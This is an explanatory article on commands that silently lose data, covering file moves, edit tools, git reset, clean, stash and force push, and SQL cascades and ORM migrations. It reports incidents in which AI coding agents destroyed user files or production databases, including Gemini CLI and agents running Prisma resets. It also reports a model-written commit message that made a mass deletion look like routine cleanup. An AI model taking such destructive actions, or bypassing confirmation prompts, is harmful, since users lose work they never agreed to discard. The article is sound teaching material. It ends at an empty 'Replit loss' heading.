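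Ana would have lost nothing if she had typed `mv jan.txt feb.txt mar.txt ../archive`. When given several sources, GNU `mv` requires the target to be an existing directory and otherwise stops before moving anything. With a wildcard, the number of sources depends on which files exist when the command runs. In a terminal session posted by zeitounator (2023), the pattern matched one file, and `mv` renamed it without warning. After a second matching file appeared, the same command failed because the target was not a directory.

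GNU `mv` also refuses to overwrite a file it has just created in the same run. Neither check works across separate commands, such as when a script loops over files and runs `mv` once for each.

### Gemini CLI and Anuraag Gupta's files

In July 2025 Anuraag Gupta, a product manager, lost a folder of files while trying out Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent for the terminal. The best-known explanation is that the agent did on Windows what Ana did above. The AI Incident Database's *Google Gemini CLI Reportedly Deletes User Files After Misinterpreting Command Sequence* dates the incident to 21 July. It refers to Gupta's own report, issue 4586 on Gemini CLI's public tracker, and its attached log, which Gupta labelled a "full powershell conversation".

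Gupta was working in a test folder called `claude-code-experiments`. He asked the agent to rename that folder "AI CLI experiments" and to move the files in it to "anuraag_xyz project", according to a Hacker News discussion of his account, copied on frontpage. Gemini replied that it could not rename the folder it was working in. As WinBuzzer's *Google’s Gemini CLI Deletes User Files, Confesses “Catastrophic” Failure* (2025) tells it, the agent then proposed to create a new folder and move the files there. It ran `mkdir` to make the folder one level up, followed by this command:

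`move * "..\anuraag_xyz project"`

The subfolders were still in the old location afterwards, according to a commenter who studied the log, and Gemini then moved them separately.

Gupta could not find the new folder and asked the agent to undo its work. Gemini searched for the files several times but could not find them, then wrote that it had "failed you completely and catastrophically" and that the `mkdir` command had "likely failed silently". It added that it could not search outside the project folder, which was now empty. Slashdot notes that Google did not answer Mashable's request for comment.

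According to Gupta's analysis, which WinBuzzer and Slashdot repeat, `mkdir` failed without Gemini detecting it, and `move` then renamed each file to "anuraag_xyz project" because the destination didn't exist. In this account, each file replaced the previous one, so only the last survived. Gupta cited Microsoft's documentation for the renaming. He also wrote that he had "almost zero knowledge" of the Windows command-line tool and had used AI to help write the analysis.

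### Does `move` behave that way?

Microsoft's page on `move` doesn't cover missing destination folders. According to tldr's *move*, the command renames a file when the target is not an existing directory, so Ana's three separate commands would rename files on Windows too. But Gemini used one command with a wildcard, and the help text of `move`, reproduced in Computer Hope's *Move command*, allows a new file name only when moving a single file.

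Two commenters in the Hacker News discussion disagree about what `move` does with several files. One says it stops with the message "Cannot move multiple files to a single file". The other says it creates the missing destination folder and puts the files there. The first account fits the help text better. The files don't overwrite each other in either account.

Another problem with Gupta's explanation is that Windows asks by default before overwriting a file. A commenter who moved a single file onto an existing one got this prompt. The explanation holds only if something turned the prompt off or answered it every time. This objection is weaker than the one about the wildcard, because Microsoft's page distinguishes only between typed commands and batch scripts and does not cover commands that another program, such as an agent's harness, passes to `cmd.exe`.

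The log's label suggests that PowerShell may have run the commands. In PowerShell, `move` is an alias for `Move-Item`, which reports an error if the destination file already exists, unless the command includes `-Force`, so repeated overwriting is even less likely there. But the leftover subfolders suggest that `cmd.exe` ran the commands, because a wildcard `move` in `cmd.exe` moves only files, while `Move-Item *` moves folders too. An agent started from a PowerShell window can still send its commands to `cmd.exe`.

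The commenter who had studied the log raised the most specific objection, which was that its output shows no file called `anuraag_xyz project`. If each file had been given the missing folder's name, the last one would have remained under that name on the desktop, one level above the test folder.

Other suggestions also have problems. One commenter wondered whether Gemini CLI had blocked `mkdir` because the new folder was outside the project. But the same restriction should have blocked `move` too, leaving the files where they were. If `mkdir` succeeded, the files should have been in the new folder, but Gupta looked there and didn't find them.

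By these accounts, the log is good evidence of what Gupta asked for, which commands Gemini issued, and that the agent couldn't find the files afterwards. The `mkdir` failure and the overwriting are both inferences. Gemini's admission adds little support for either, because the agent was reconstructing events from the same conversation and wrote "likely". `mkdir` normally prints an error when it fails, so a silent failure would also need explaining.

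WinBuzzer reports that Gupta mainly criticized the agent for never performing a "read-after-write" check, in this case listing the new folder before moving anything into it. That would have caught a failed `mkdir`. Ending the destination with a backslash would also have helped. When a commenter tried `move` with a trailing backslash and a missing folder, the command returned a path-not-found error and moved no files.

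### Edits that land in the wrong place

Overwriting can also happen inside a file. Suppose an agent reads `app.py` and decides that lines 40 to 52 are obsolete, but first adds an import at the top of the file. The obsolete code is now on lines 41 to 53. If the agent then runs `sed -i '40,52d' app.py`, the command returns zero but deletes the line before the obsolete code, which the agent meant to keep, and leaves the last obsolete line in place.

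Coding agents often edit through a tool in the harness instead of `sed`, but the tool still has to locate the code to change. Althoubi (2026), in *Look Before You Leap*, measured how often different ways of locating it go wrong. For each of 640 edits to 224 real Python files, Althoubi constructed the correct result, then expressed the edit in several formats. Some trials applied the edit to the original file. Others applied it after the file had changed in a way that might happen between reading and editing, such as different indentation or lines added or removed above the target. Comparing each result with the correct file showed whether the edit had succeeded, failed with an error, or silently changed the wrong code.

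The table gives the results for files that had changed in this way. On unchanged files, all five formats succeeded every time.

| How the edit finds its place | Correct | Silently wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Exact quotation of the old code | 17.6% | 0% |
| Quotation, ignoring differences in spacing | 57.1% | 0% |
| Approximate match to the quotation | 97.7% | 2.3% |
| Unified diff (quotes the lines around the change) | 37.5–53.6% | 0% |
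| Line numbers | 0% | 99.1% |

The 99.1% figure applies when the line numbers are out of date, and does not estimate how often agents damage files overall. A shift of one line was enough to produce it, because an edit that refers only to positions will almost inevitably hit the wrong lines once those positions have changed. The other formats' failures are more informative. When the quoted code no longer matched, the edit usually stopped with an error, and an agent can then reread the file and retry.

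Even in unchanged files, edits that specified a function by name replaced a different function with the same name in 12.7% of cases. In Python, two classes in one file can each have a function called `save`, so the name alone doesn't identify which one to replace.

Quoting the old code is not complete protection either. The zero rates depend on the tool refusing an edit when the quotation matches more than one place. When Althoubi let the tool take the first match, edits with exact quotations went silently wrong in 2.0% of trials. Approximate matching became much worse for edits that changed a file in two or more places, with 39.3% silently wrong, because each part quoted less code to match against.

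Althoubi also built a stricter tool that requires a minimum amount of quoted code and accepts an approximate match only if the match is close and clearly better than the next best. It made one silent error in 8,320 trials, but it applied only 51% of single edits to changed files, compared with 98% for ordinary approximate matching.

All these edits and changes were artificial. Althoubi tested only nine edits written by an actual model, all of them valid, so the experiment does not show how often agents work with outdated line numbers. It also counts every refused edit as recoverable, though whether it is depends on what the agent does next. A commenter in the discussion of Gupta's case describes GitHub Copilot, another coding agent, garbling a file with a badly formatted diff. Copilot said it would delete the file and recreate it from memory, but it no longer had enough of the original in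 its context to do so.

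## Git commands that discard work or rewrite shared history

The user whose file Copilot garbled could have quickly restored it from an earlier copy. Most programmers keep such copies with git, a program that records successive versions of a project, and rely on it to undo mistakes, including an agent's. But several everyday git commands delete work that git has no copy of, and others remove collaborators' work from a shared server.

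### Where git keeps work

Suppose Ana saves an edit to `report.py`. The change is now in her working files, the ordinary files in the project folder. When she runs `git add report.py`, git copies the file's contents into the `.git` directory and lists the file in the staging area (or index), which is a draft of the next commit. `git commit` then turns the draft into a commit, which is a snapshot of the whole project with a message and a link to the previous commit. Git identifies each commit by a hash, a long number calculated from the commit's contents.

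A branch is a name, such as `main`, that points to one commit. Each new commit on the branch moves the pointer forward. `HEAD` refers to the commit currently checked out, normally the latest on the current branch, and `HEAD~1` refers to the one before it. Git also keeps a local log, called the reflog, of where `HEAD` and each branch have pointed. A repository usually has a remote, which is another copy on a server such as GitHub. `git push` sends commits to the remote, and `git fetch` downloads them.

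The introductory book on Git's website states that anything committed "can almost always be recovered". *Undoing and recovering*, a lesson in CodeRefinery's programming course, extends this to staged work. Git has no copy of edits that exist only in the working files.

"Almost always" has a time limit. If no branch, tag or reflog entry leads to a commit any more, git's clean-up command, `git gc`, may delete it. Git's configuration manual gives these default periods:

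| What git keeps | For how long |
|---|---|
| A reflog entry for a commit still in the branch's history | 90 days |
| A reflog entry for a commit no longer in that history | 30 days |
| Stored data to which nothing leads | two weeks, then until the next clean-up |

Some git commands start the clean-up automatically once a repository holds about 6,700 loose objects (pieces of data that git has not packed together). A small project may therefore keep abandoned commits for much longer than 30 days. But recipes for shrinking a repository often contain `git reflog expire --expire=now --all` and `git gc --prune=now`, which together delete every abandoned commit immediately.

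The recovery rule also holds only if the `.git` directory survives. Running `rm -rf` on a project folder deletes that directory too, leaving only what someone had pushed or copied elsewhere.

### Hard reset

`git reset --hard` makes the working files and the staging area match a commit, which discards all uncommitted changes to tracked files. It uses `HEAD` if you don't name a commit. Naming a commit such as `HEAD~3` also moves the branch back three commits.

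Ana can get those three commits back. According to Git's manual page for `reset`, git first saves the branch's old position as `ORIG_HEAD`, and the reflog lists it too. `git reset --hard ORIG_HEAD` restores the branch to that position, but it also discards any edits Ana has made in the meantime.

Staged work is harder to recover if it was never committed. `git add` stores a file's contents, but the file's name and folder are recorded only in the staging area until someone commits it, and a hard reset overwrites the staging area. In a message on git's mailing list, Couder quotes a user who had created a repository, staged everything with `git add .`, decided against including the research data and ran `git reset --hard`. Git deleted the files, and the user recovered their contents but not their names or directories. Couder replied that if the repository had already had a commit, `git reset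 --keep` would have left the new files in place.

A hard reset can destroy untracked files, meaning files that nobody has added to git, although people often assume it leaves them alone. It usually does, but if the target commit contains a file at the same path, git overwrites the untracked one. Similarly, if the commit contains a file called `data` and the user has an untracked folder called `data`, git deletes the folder to make room for the file. An earlier edition of Git's manual stated that untracked files and directories in the way are "simply deleted", whereas the current one has the milder "may overwrite untracked files". According to Git's change history, the developer Elijah Newren revised the documentation in September 2021 to "call out commands that nuke untracked files/directories".

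One git user worked out that a file counts as tracked as soon as someone stages it, so a hard reset removes a newly added file that is in no commit. In another message on the list, Hamano, who maintains git, traced the user's confusion to the manual's use of "tracked", which git's glossary did not define.

### An agent undoes its own commit

Suppose Ana asks a coding agent to make a program faster. The latest commit is H. The agent changes `parser.py`, deletes an old list called `todo.md` and commits the result as K. While it runs the tests, Ana edits and saves files in the same project. The tests fail, and the agent removes its commit with `git reset --hard HEAD~1`.

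| File | State before the reset | After the reset | What git can give back |
|---|---|---|---|
| `parser.py` | the agent's version, in K | version from H | the agent's version |
| `report.py` | edited by Ana, not staged | version from H | nothing |
| `style.css` | edited and staged by Ana | version from H | the edited contents, without a name |
| `chart.py` | new, staged by Ana | deleted | the contents, without a name |
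| `todo.md` | new list by Ana, not staged | old list from H | nothing |
| `ideas.md` | new, not staged | unchanged | not lost |

The command prints one line, such as `HEAD is now at 4f1c2aa Add parser`, and returns zero, with no sign that Ana's edits are gone. Git can fully restore only the agent's work, which no one needs back. Ana's best chance of recovering her edits to `report.py` is the undo history of an editor that is still open, or the agent's session log if the agent read the file after she changed it.

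Even a model trained to preserve a user's edits has to check for them. `git status` would have listed all of her files, provided the agent ran it just before the reset and not at the start of the task.

`git reset --keep HEAD~1` also removes the commit, but it leaves local edits alone. If a file that differs between the two commits also has local edits, the command stops without changing anything. Here it would have stopped because of the clash over `todo.md`. Without that clash, it would have removed K and left all of Ana's work in her folder. The `--merge` option is less safe than it sounds because it discards staged edits and keeps only unstaged ones, so Ana would keep `report.py` but lose `style.css`.

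### Restoring and cleaning the working files

`git restore .` and its older equivalent `git checkout -- .` replace the working files in the current directory and its subdirectories with their staged versions, which match the last commit if nothing has been staged since. Both commands discard unstaged edits without printing anything, and git can't recover those edits because it never had a copy. Staged changes, commits and untracked files survive.

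`git restore --staged report.py` takes the file's edits out of the next commit but leaves them in the file. Without `--staged`, the command destroys them. `git status` prints the destructive form above its list of modified files, with a note that it discards changes.

`git checkout` can also overwrite local edits. `git checkout draft` switches to the branch `draft` and stops if the switch would overwrite them, but `git checkout draft -- .` copies that branch's files over the current ones without checking for local edits.

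`git clean` deletes files that git does not track, starting from the current directory. By default it requires `-f`, so the presence of that option is little evidence of what the user intended. The command is often run as `git clean -fdx`. According to Git's manual page, `-d` makes it also go into untracked directories, and `-x` makes it also delete ignored files, which are those that match a list in the project's `.gitignore` file.

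`git clean -fdx` deletes ignored files, and git cannot restore them. Most are build products and downloaded packages that a program can create again, and the manual recommends `-x` for testing a build from a clean folder. But projects also ignore `.env`, a file that holds passwords and access keys, so that nobody commits it. They often ignore local databases and large data files for similar reasons. The command prints what it removes unless the user adds `-q`, but for a folder of 10,000 files it prints only one line, such as `Removing data/`.

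`git clean` requires a second `-f` to delete a directory that contains its own git repository. `git clean -ffdx` deletes the inner repository along with its `.git` directory, including the commits stored there. Adding `-n` lists what the command would delete without deleting it. `git stash --all` also cleans the folder, but saves untracked and ignored files before removing them.

### Dropped stashes and deleted branches

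`git stash` sets unfinished edits aside so that the user can work on something else. According to Git's manual page for `stash`, each stash is a commit. A reference points to the newest stash, and that reference's reflog lists the older ones. `git stash drop` removes a stash's reflog entry, which would otherwise have protected the commit. According to the manual, dropped stashes "cannot be recovered through the normal safety mechanisms".

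After a stash is dropped, its commit still exists for a while, but Git's clean-up can delete it once it is two weeks old. Git generally counts the two weeks from when it wrote the data, so the next clean-up may delete a stash made in August and dropped in October. Running `git reflog expire --expire=now --all` to shrink a repository is more drastic, because it empties the list of stashes along with the other reflogs.

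`git stash drop` prints the hash of the stash it deletes, as the tutorial site Baeldung points out, and running `git stash apply` with that hash restores the edits. If the terminal has been closed, the git manual has a recipe that searches for abandoned commits with "WIP" in their message. The recipe finds stashes with git's default message, which begins with "WIP on", but misses any with a custom message that doesn't contain "WIP".

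Stash numbers also change as stashes are added and dropped. The newest stash is always `stash@{0}`, so after Ana drops it, the old `stash@{1}` becomes `stash@{0}`. If she then drops `stash@{1}`, intending to delete the second stash on the original list, she deletes the third instead.

`git branch -D charts` usually does less harm than dropping a stash. The lower-case `-d` won't delete a branch whose commits exist nowhere else, and `-D` skips that check. Both options delete only the pointer and the branch's own reflog. Git prints the hash of the last commit, as in `Deleted branch charts (was 7be2f10).`, and `git branch charts 7be2f10` restores the branch. If Ana has worked on the branch in this copy of the repository, the reflog of `HEAD` also lists its commits, by default for at least 30 days.

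### Two people and one force push

Normally `git push` can only extend a branch. Git accepts a push if the remote branch's current commit is an ancestor of the new one, meaning the new history includes everything in the old. A force push (`git push --force`) turns this check off. The `git push` manual page illustrates the result with three commits, X, A and B. Here Ana and her colleague Ben share the branch `main`, and the table shows which commit `main` points to in each copy of the repository.

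| Step | Remote | Ana's copy | Ben's copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both start from the same commit | X | X | X |
| Ana commits A and pushes it | A | A | X |
| Ben commits B on top of X | A | A | B |
| Ben runs `git push`, and git rejects it | A | A | B |
| Ben runs `git push --force` | B | A | B |

The remote's history was X then A, and now it is X then B, so Ana's commit, A, is no longer on the shared branch. Ana still has it in her own copy. Ben never had it, because his rejected push did not download it, and anyone who clones the repository now gets a history without A. The commit remains on the server, though no branch points to it, until a clean-up there removes it.

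Ben sees a line with a plus sign, the old hash, the new hash and the words "forced update". The old hash is Ana's commit A, so this line is the best record of the loss, but it doesn't show that the commit was someone else's. Ana sees nothing until her next fetch. If she then merges Ben's commit B into her copy and pushes, the branch contains both commits. If she runs `git reset --hard origin/main`, a common way to match the remote, she removes A from her branch too, and only her reflog still references it.

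Ben could have avoided this by running `git pull`, which combines the two histories, or by using `--force-with-lease`, which refuses to overwrite commits that arrived since his last fetch. He does have to force the push if he wants to replace a commit he has already pushed with one he corrected using `git commit --amend`. According to the manual, this is appropriate only if nobody has fetched the original, which Ben can't check from his machine.

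`git push` can overwrite or delete remote branches without the `--force` flag. The plus sign in `git push origin +main` forces the push to `main`. The colon in `git push origin :draft` deletes `draft` from the remote, unless the server's settings forbid it. `git push --mirror` can overwrite or delete every branch on the remote at once.

The `push.default` setting also affects which branches `git push --force` overwrites. Normally the command pushes only the current branch. If Ana has set `push.default` to `matching`, it pushes every branch whose name exists both locally and on the remote. Suppose she is working on `draft` and hasn't updated her local `main` for two weeks. Her force push then replaces the remote `main` with her old copy, removing two weeks of her colleagues' commits from it.

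### The Jenkins repositories in 2013

On 10 November 2013, Jenkins, a free program that builds and tests software, lost the latest commits from branches in many of its repositories because of forced pushes. One of the project's 680 developers had a folder with copies of 186 Jenkins repositories, all about two months old. According to *Summary Report* (Kawaguchi, 2013), the developer started Gerrit, a code-review program, and pointed it at that folder. Gerrit's replication plugin was partly misconfigured and treated the official repositories on GitHub as mirrors of the local ones. The plugin, which used forced pushes by default, sent the old copies to GitHub without the developer typing a push command.

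Kawaguchi, who created Jenkins, calls the missing commits "misplaced", since GitHub's servers still held them and only the branches pointed to the wrong commits. Several developers noticed by early afternoon, Greenwich time. Those with up-to-date copies pushed them back, which restored most of the popular plugins within 24 hours. This did not work for every repository, because some had several maintainers, none of whom could be sure of having made the last push, and many plugin authors did not follow the project's mailing list. GitHub's staff reset most of the remaining branches. The project then wrote a script that worked out the correct positions from GitHub's public record of activity and found about a dozen branches that the staff had missed. By the middle of the following week, the project had recovered everything.

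The recovery took days because, as Kawaguchi explains, git keeps versions of files but not of branch positions. The server's reflog would have listed the old positions, but GitHub did not give users access to it. He recommends that anyone who runs a git server turn on the reflog, and he warns that blocking forced pushes is not enough, because people can also delete branches by accident.

The Jenkins developers kept their policy of giving most contributors access to most repositories, but asked GitHub for an option to disable force pushes, which its product for companies already had. A year later, the makers of Chef, a server configuration tool, accidentally force-pushed another branch over the main branch of their own repository. They rolled it back and reapplied the intended commits. Chef (2014) reports that GitHub's support staff could by then disable force pushes for a repository on request,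 and that Chef's makers asked them to do so.

### Ten Claude Code sessions and one staging area

Git commands that are harmless on their own can also cause problems in combination. A user writing in the newsletter spikelab described running ten Claude Code sessions at once on one repository, so all ten shared a staging area. The user had set up one script to automatically stage each file that Claude edited. When a session ended, a second script committed everything in the staging area, with a message that a language model wrote from the list of changes.

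At 03:33 one night, this produced a commit that deleted 876 files and 181,122 lines from the project's latest version. No session had discussed deleting anything. The session responsible had been about adding a feature to an audio transcription tool. By the user's account, the file that holds the staging area had gone missing a few minutes earlier:

1. The first script ran `git add` on the transcript file that Claude had just edited.
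2. Git found no staging area and created a new one that listed only that file.
3. The second script committed it. A commit records the staging area as the complete project, so git treated every file that was not listed as deleted.
4. The model wrote the message "chore: remove archived logs and obsolete project files".

The commit message describes the recorded changes quite accurately, and anyone skimming the history would have taken it for routine cleanup. The user noticed only because the editor suddenly showed hundreds of untracked files.

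The steps after the staging area disappeared follow from how git works, but the cause of the disappearance is less certain. Claude read its own session logs and concluded that two sessions had collided while one was replacing the file. Git is built to prevent this. It writes the new staging area to a temporary file, which also serves as a lock against other git commands, and then renames it over the old one in a single step, so on an ordinary disk the staging area should never be missing. The sessions ran in a Docker container that shared the folder with the host computer, and the sharing may have weakened that guarantee, though the post does not test this.

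The commit removed the files from git's record but left them on the user's disk. `git clean -fd` would then have deleted them, because git no longer tracked them. A colleague who pulled the commit would also have lost their own copies. The user recovered the project with `git checkout` from the previous commit. That command overwrites the working files with old versions, so it would have discarded any edits made since that commit. `git reset HEAD~1`, without `--hard`, would have repaired the record and left the files untouched.

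The user then added two checks. Before staging a file, the first script now rebuilds the staging area if it lists fewer than half as many files as the last commit. The second script blocks any commit with more than ten deletions if they outnumber the additions. The user's longer-term solution is to give every session its own worktree, a separate project folder with its own staging area. Worktrees of one repository still share branches and a list of stashes, so `git stash drop` in one session can remove edits that another session put aside.

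## SQL statements and schema migrations that delete more than they name

Git can restore an online shop's code but not its customer and order records, which are normally stored in a database on a server and not in git. People and programs change a database by sending it statements in a language called SQL, and one short statement can delete a million records.

### Tables, foreign keys and transactions

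A relational database stores data in tables. Each row is one record, such as a customer, and each column holds one kind of fact, such as a name. A foreign key is a column whose values must match a row in another table. In the database for Ana's shop, each row in `orders` has a `customer_id` that refers to a row in `customers`, and the database rejects an order for a customer who isn't in `customers`.

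A transaction is a group of statements that take effect together or not at all. It starts with `BEGIN` and ends with either `COMMIT`, which makes the changes permanent, or `ROLLBACK`, which undoes them. Without `BEGIN`, the database systems PostgreSQL and MySQL commit each statement as soon as it finishes, a default called autocommit. After a commit, recovering a deleted row requires a backup.

### Conditions that match every row

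`DELETE FROM orders WHERE status = 'cancelled';` deletes the cancelled orders. Without the `WHERE` clause, it deletes every order and leaves "a valid, but empty table" (PostgreSQL documentation, *DELETE*).

People seldom leave out the condition on purpose. At PostgreSQL's prompt, a stray semicolon after `orders` ends the statement early, so the database empties the table and then reports a syntax error for the rest of the line. Many database editors run only the highlighted text, so highlighting just the first line of a two-line statement runs it without its condition. Program code can lose the condition too. In versions up to 7, Prisma, a database tool for JavaScript programs, by default ignored a filter whose value was `undefined`. If the variable holding a customer's number was `undefined`, a call meant to delete that customer's orders deleted everybody's, much as an empty shell variable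 widens `rm -rf "$dir"/*`.

A condition can also be present and still match everything. Ana has a table called `closed_accounts` and wants to delete the orders of the customers in it:

```
DELETE FROM orders
WHERE customer_id IN (SELECT customer_id FROM closed_accounts);
```

The part in parentheses is a subquery, which should produce a list of customer numbers. But the column in `closed_accounts` is called `id`, and the table has no `customer_id`. If Ana ran the subquery alone, the database would report an error. Inside the larger statement, the subquery runs without error because SQL allows it to use columns from the statement around it. When the database doesn't find `customer_id` in `closed_accounts`, it uses the one in `orders`.

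The condition now compares each order's customer number with itself. With three closed accounts and 5,000 orders, Ana might expect to delete a dozen rows, but PostgreSQL prints `DELETE 5000`. If `closed_accounts` is empty, the statement deletes nothing, so it can pass a test on a new database and delete every order later.

Putting the table's name in front of the column prevents this. `SELECT closed_accounts.customer_id FROM closed_accounts` can only refer to the missing column, so the database stops with an error. A program that checks for a missing `WHERE` would not catch the mistake, since the statement has one.

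### One customer and 161 rows

A foreign key also determines what happens when someone deletes the row it refers to. By default, PostgreSQL refuses the deletion. With `ON DELETE CASCADE`, it deletes the referring rows as well. Ana's shop uses this rule twice:

```
CREATE TABLE orders (
    id integer PRIMARY KEY,
    customer_id integer REFERENCES customers ON DELETE CASCADE
);
CREATE TABLE order_items (
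    id integer PRIMARY KEY,
    order_id integer REFERENCES orders ON DELETE CASCADE
);
```

Customer 7 has placed 40 orders of three items each. Ana runs `DELETE FROM customers WHERE id = 7;`.

| Table | Rows deleted | Included in PostgreSQL's count |
|---|---|---|
| `customers` | 1 | yes |
| `orders` | 40 | no |
| `order_items` | 120 | no |
| Total | 161 | `DELETE 1` |

PostgreSQL's manual defines the count in `DELETE 1` as the number of rows deleted and does not mention cascades. In practice, the count includes only rows from the table named in the statement. Adding `RETURNING *`, which prints the deleted rows, would show Ana the customer but none of the orders. CockroachDB, a database that uses much of the same SQL, has the same problem, and Cockroach Labs' *Foreign Key Constraint* advises caution with `CASCADE` because it doesn't list what it drops or updates. Ana meant to delete one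 customer, so `DELETE 1` is also the output she expected.

PostgreSQL's manual recommends a cascade when the referring row is part of the row it refers to and can't exist without it, as with an item in an order. For independent things, it recommends refusing the deletion, so that anyone who wants to delete both has to write two statements. By that test, the second rule in Ana's database is sound, but the first is doubtful because an accountant may need an order long after the customer has left. If a `payments` table had referred to `orders` without a cascade, and even one of the 40 orders had a payment, PostgreSQL would have cancelled the whole deletion.

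The cascade rule is defined on `orders`, so Ana wouldn't find it in the statement that created `customers`. PostgreSQL's command-line program, `psql`, lists it under "Referenced by" when she types `\d customers`. But that list shows only the tables that reference `customers` directly, so she would have to run `\d orders` as well to discover the items.

`TRUNCATE` empties a table faster than `DELETE`. PostgreSQL rejects it on a table that other tables reference through foreign keys, unless the command includes those tables too. Adding `CASCADE` empties those tables automatically, along with any that reference them in turn. PostgreSQL's *TRUNCATE(7)* tells users to be "very careful" with `CASCADE`.

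Suppose a PostgreSQL table called `customers` has a foreign key to `countries`, and a programmer wants to reload the list of countries. `TRUNCATE countries CASCADE` empties `countries` along with `customers`, `orders` and `order_items`, which refer to it directly or indirectly. Even customers with no country recorded are removed, and a foreign key that forbids deletions doesn't prevent this, because `TRUNCATE` ignores `ON DELETE` rules. PostgreSQL prints a notice for each additional table but doesn't report how many rows were removed. `DROP TABLE countries CASCADE` destroys less, although it sounds more drastic, because it deletes `countries` and the foreign key that refers to it but leaves the customers in place.

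### What a transaction can undo

Ana could have tried her deletion inside a transaction and counted the rows in a related table before and after:

```
BEGIN;
SELECT count(*) FROM order_items;     -- 9120
DELETE FROM customers WHERE id = 7;   -- DELETE 1
SELECT count(*) FROM order_items;     -- 9000
ROLLBACK;
```

The second count reveals the cascade, and `ROLLBACK` restores all 161 rows. A simpler habit is to first run the statement with `SELECT *` in place of `DELETE`. If a condition is missing or a subquery is misdirected, this prints every order in the shop, but it doesn't reveal a cascade because it prints only customer 7.

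A transaction ends when its connection closes, so a coding agent that runs each statement in a separate `psql` command can't roll back a deletion. Suppose the agent runs `psql -c "BEGIN"`, then `psql -c "DELETE FROM orders"`, then `psql -c "ROLLBACK"`. Each command opens its own connection, so the `DELETE` runs outside the transaction and autocommit makes it permanent. The last command prints a warning that no transaction is in progress and returns zero. For the rollback to work, the agent has to send all three statements through one connection.

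MySQL has a further trap. When it receives a statement that changes the structure of the database, such as `ALTER TABLE`, it first commits whatever the current transaction has done so far:

```
START TRANSACTION;
DELETE FROM orders WHERE customer_id = 7;
ALTER TABLE customers ADD COLUMN note text;
ROLLBACK;
```

In MySQL, `ALTER TABLE` commits the open transaction, even if the transaction's earlier changes were to a different table. If a transaction deletes rows and then runs `ALTER TABLE`, a later `ROLLBACK` succeeds but doesn't restore the rows. `DROP TABLE` and `TRUNCATE` also commit the transaction in MySQL, whereas PostgreSQL can roll back all three. A schema migration that fails halfway on MySQL therefore leaves the changes it had already made in place.

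MySQL's command-line program has a `--safe-updates` option, also called `--i-am-a-dummy`, that rejects a `DELETE` or `UPDATE` unless its condition uses an indexed column or the statement limits the number of rows. This stops a deletion with no condition and would normally stop Ana's faulty subquery, for which MySQL has to read the whole table. It allows a deletion with `WHERE id = 7` and everything that cascades from it, and it doesn't apply to `TRUNCATE` or `DROP`. Some users bypass it by writing `WHERE id > 0`. The option works only in sessions where someone has turned it on, and `psql` has no equivalent.

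### Schema changes that a tool writes

Many programmers rarely write SQL. They use an object-relational mapper (ORM), a library that lets a program treat a row as an object and generates the SQL for it. The programmer describes the tables in code, in what is called a schema. When the schema changes, the ORM produces a migration, a file of statements that updates an existing database to match. Prisma and Drizzle are ORMs for JavaScript and TypeScript, and the web frameworks Rails (Ruby) and Django (Python) each include one.

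Renaming a column shows what can go wrong. Ana changes `name` to `full_name` in the description of `customers`. A tool that compares the two versions finds that one column has gone and another has appeared, which fits two different migrations:

```
-- keeps the names
ALTER TABLE customers RENAME COLUMN name TO full_name;

-- deletes them
ALTER TABLE customers DROP COLUMN name;
ALTER TABLE customers ADD COLUMN full_name text;
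```

Both produce the same table structure. On a test database without customers they can't be told apart, so automated tests pass either way.

The tools handle this differently. Prisma up to version 7 writes the second form, and its documentation tells users to edit the file by hand before running it. Rails leaves the migration to the programmer, who writes `rename_column`. Drizzle and Django prompt the user to say whether the change is a rename. Django does this only if the column's definition is otherwise unchanged, so renaming a column and changing its type in one step produces a drop and an add. With `--noinput`, an option for unattended runs, Django skips the prompt and treats the change as a drop and an add. If the new column is required and has no default value, Django then stops, because it has no value to put in existing rows. If the column may be empty, Django writes the destructive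 migration without a warning.

In SQLite, a small database found in phones and many desktop programs, an even milder change can delete data. SQLite has traditionally offered few ways to alter an existing column, so migration tools create a new table, copy the rows into it, drop the old table and rename the new one. When foreign keys are active, SQLite deletes a table's rows before dropping it, which triggers any cascading deletes in tables that reference it. A migration that only makes a customer's email address compulsory can therefore empty `orders` and `order_items` while leaving `customers` intact. Tools can turn foreign keys off beforehand, but SQLite ignores attempts to do so inside a transaction, which is where carefully written tools run migrations.

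ORMs can also carry out cascades. With Django's usual `on_delete=CASCADE`, Django finds and deletes the related rows itself, and the database contains no cascade rule. Someone who inspects the database would therefore conclude that a customer with orders can't be deleted. That is true in raw SQL, but in Python `customer.delete()` removes all 161 rows. Unlike PostgreSQL, Django reports all the deleted rows, with a total and a count for each table, though only after the deletion. In Rails, if the code declares `dependent: :destroy` on a customer's orders, `customer.destroy` deletes them too, while `customer.delete` skips that step. To avoid such losses, some programs only mark rows as deleted.

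### Reset and push commands

Programmers often rebuild their own test databases, so ORMs provide short commands for it. Some wipe the database and recreate it. Others, usually called "push", skip the migration files and change the database directly to match the schema, deleting whatever doesn't fit.

| Command | Effect on existing data | What can stop it |
|---|---|---|
| `prisma migrate reset` (up to version 7) | deletes everything and reruns the migrations | a prompt, unless `--force` |
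| `prisma db push` (up to version 7) | drops tables and columns missing from the schema | a warning, unless `--accept-data-loss` |
| `drizzle-kit push` | the same | a prompt, unless `--force` |
| `bin/rails db:reset` | deletes the database and rebuilds it from the schema file | refused on a production database, unless a variable overrides this |
| `manage.py flush` (Django) | empties every table | a prompt, unless `--noinput` |
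| `manage.py migrate shop zero` (Django) | undoes all migrations of the application `shop`, dropping its tables | nothing |

These commands usually take the database's address and password from an environment variable such as `DATABASE_URL`, which often comes from the project's `.env` file. None of them names the database itself. A command that is normally harmless on Ana's laptop wipes her shop's production database, the one her customers use, if that file contains its address.

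Wisp's *How to Forensically Investigate a Database Wipe* traces one of the company's losses to a Prisma command that a coding agent ran in a folder whose `.env` file held the production address. The agent had never looked for production credentials. Wisp had restricted its automated release process to two safe Prisma commands, but the agent wasn't using that process. Madden (2026), in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*, cites a report on Claude Code's tracker in which a request about a single field ended with 87 dropped tables, again because `.env` pointed to production.

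Madden, who works for Prisma, acknowledges that older versions suggested `prisma migrate reset` when they found a database in a state they couldn't handle. When a command stopped because nobody was there to answer its prompt, the error message included a way to bypass the prompt: "Use --force to run this command without user interaction." Later releases no longer suggest resets, and they ask for human consent if they detect an agent.

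Rails has a better check than a prompt. When it runs migrations, it stores the environment's name in a database table. `db:reset` checks that name first, so it won't wipe a production database even when run from a laptop whose settings point to that database by mistake. The error message also includes the name of the variable that turns the check off.

### The Replit loss

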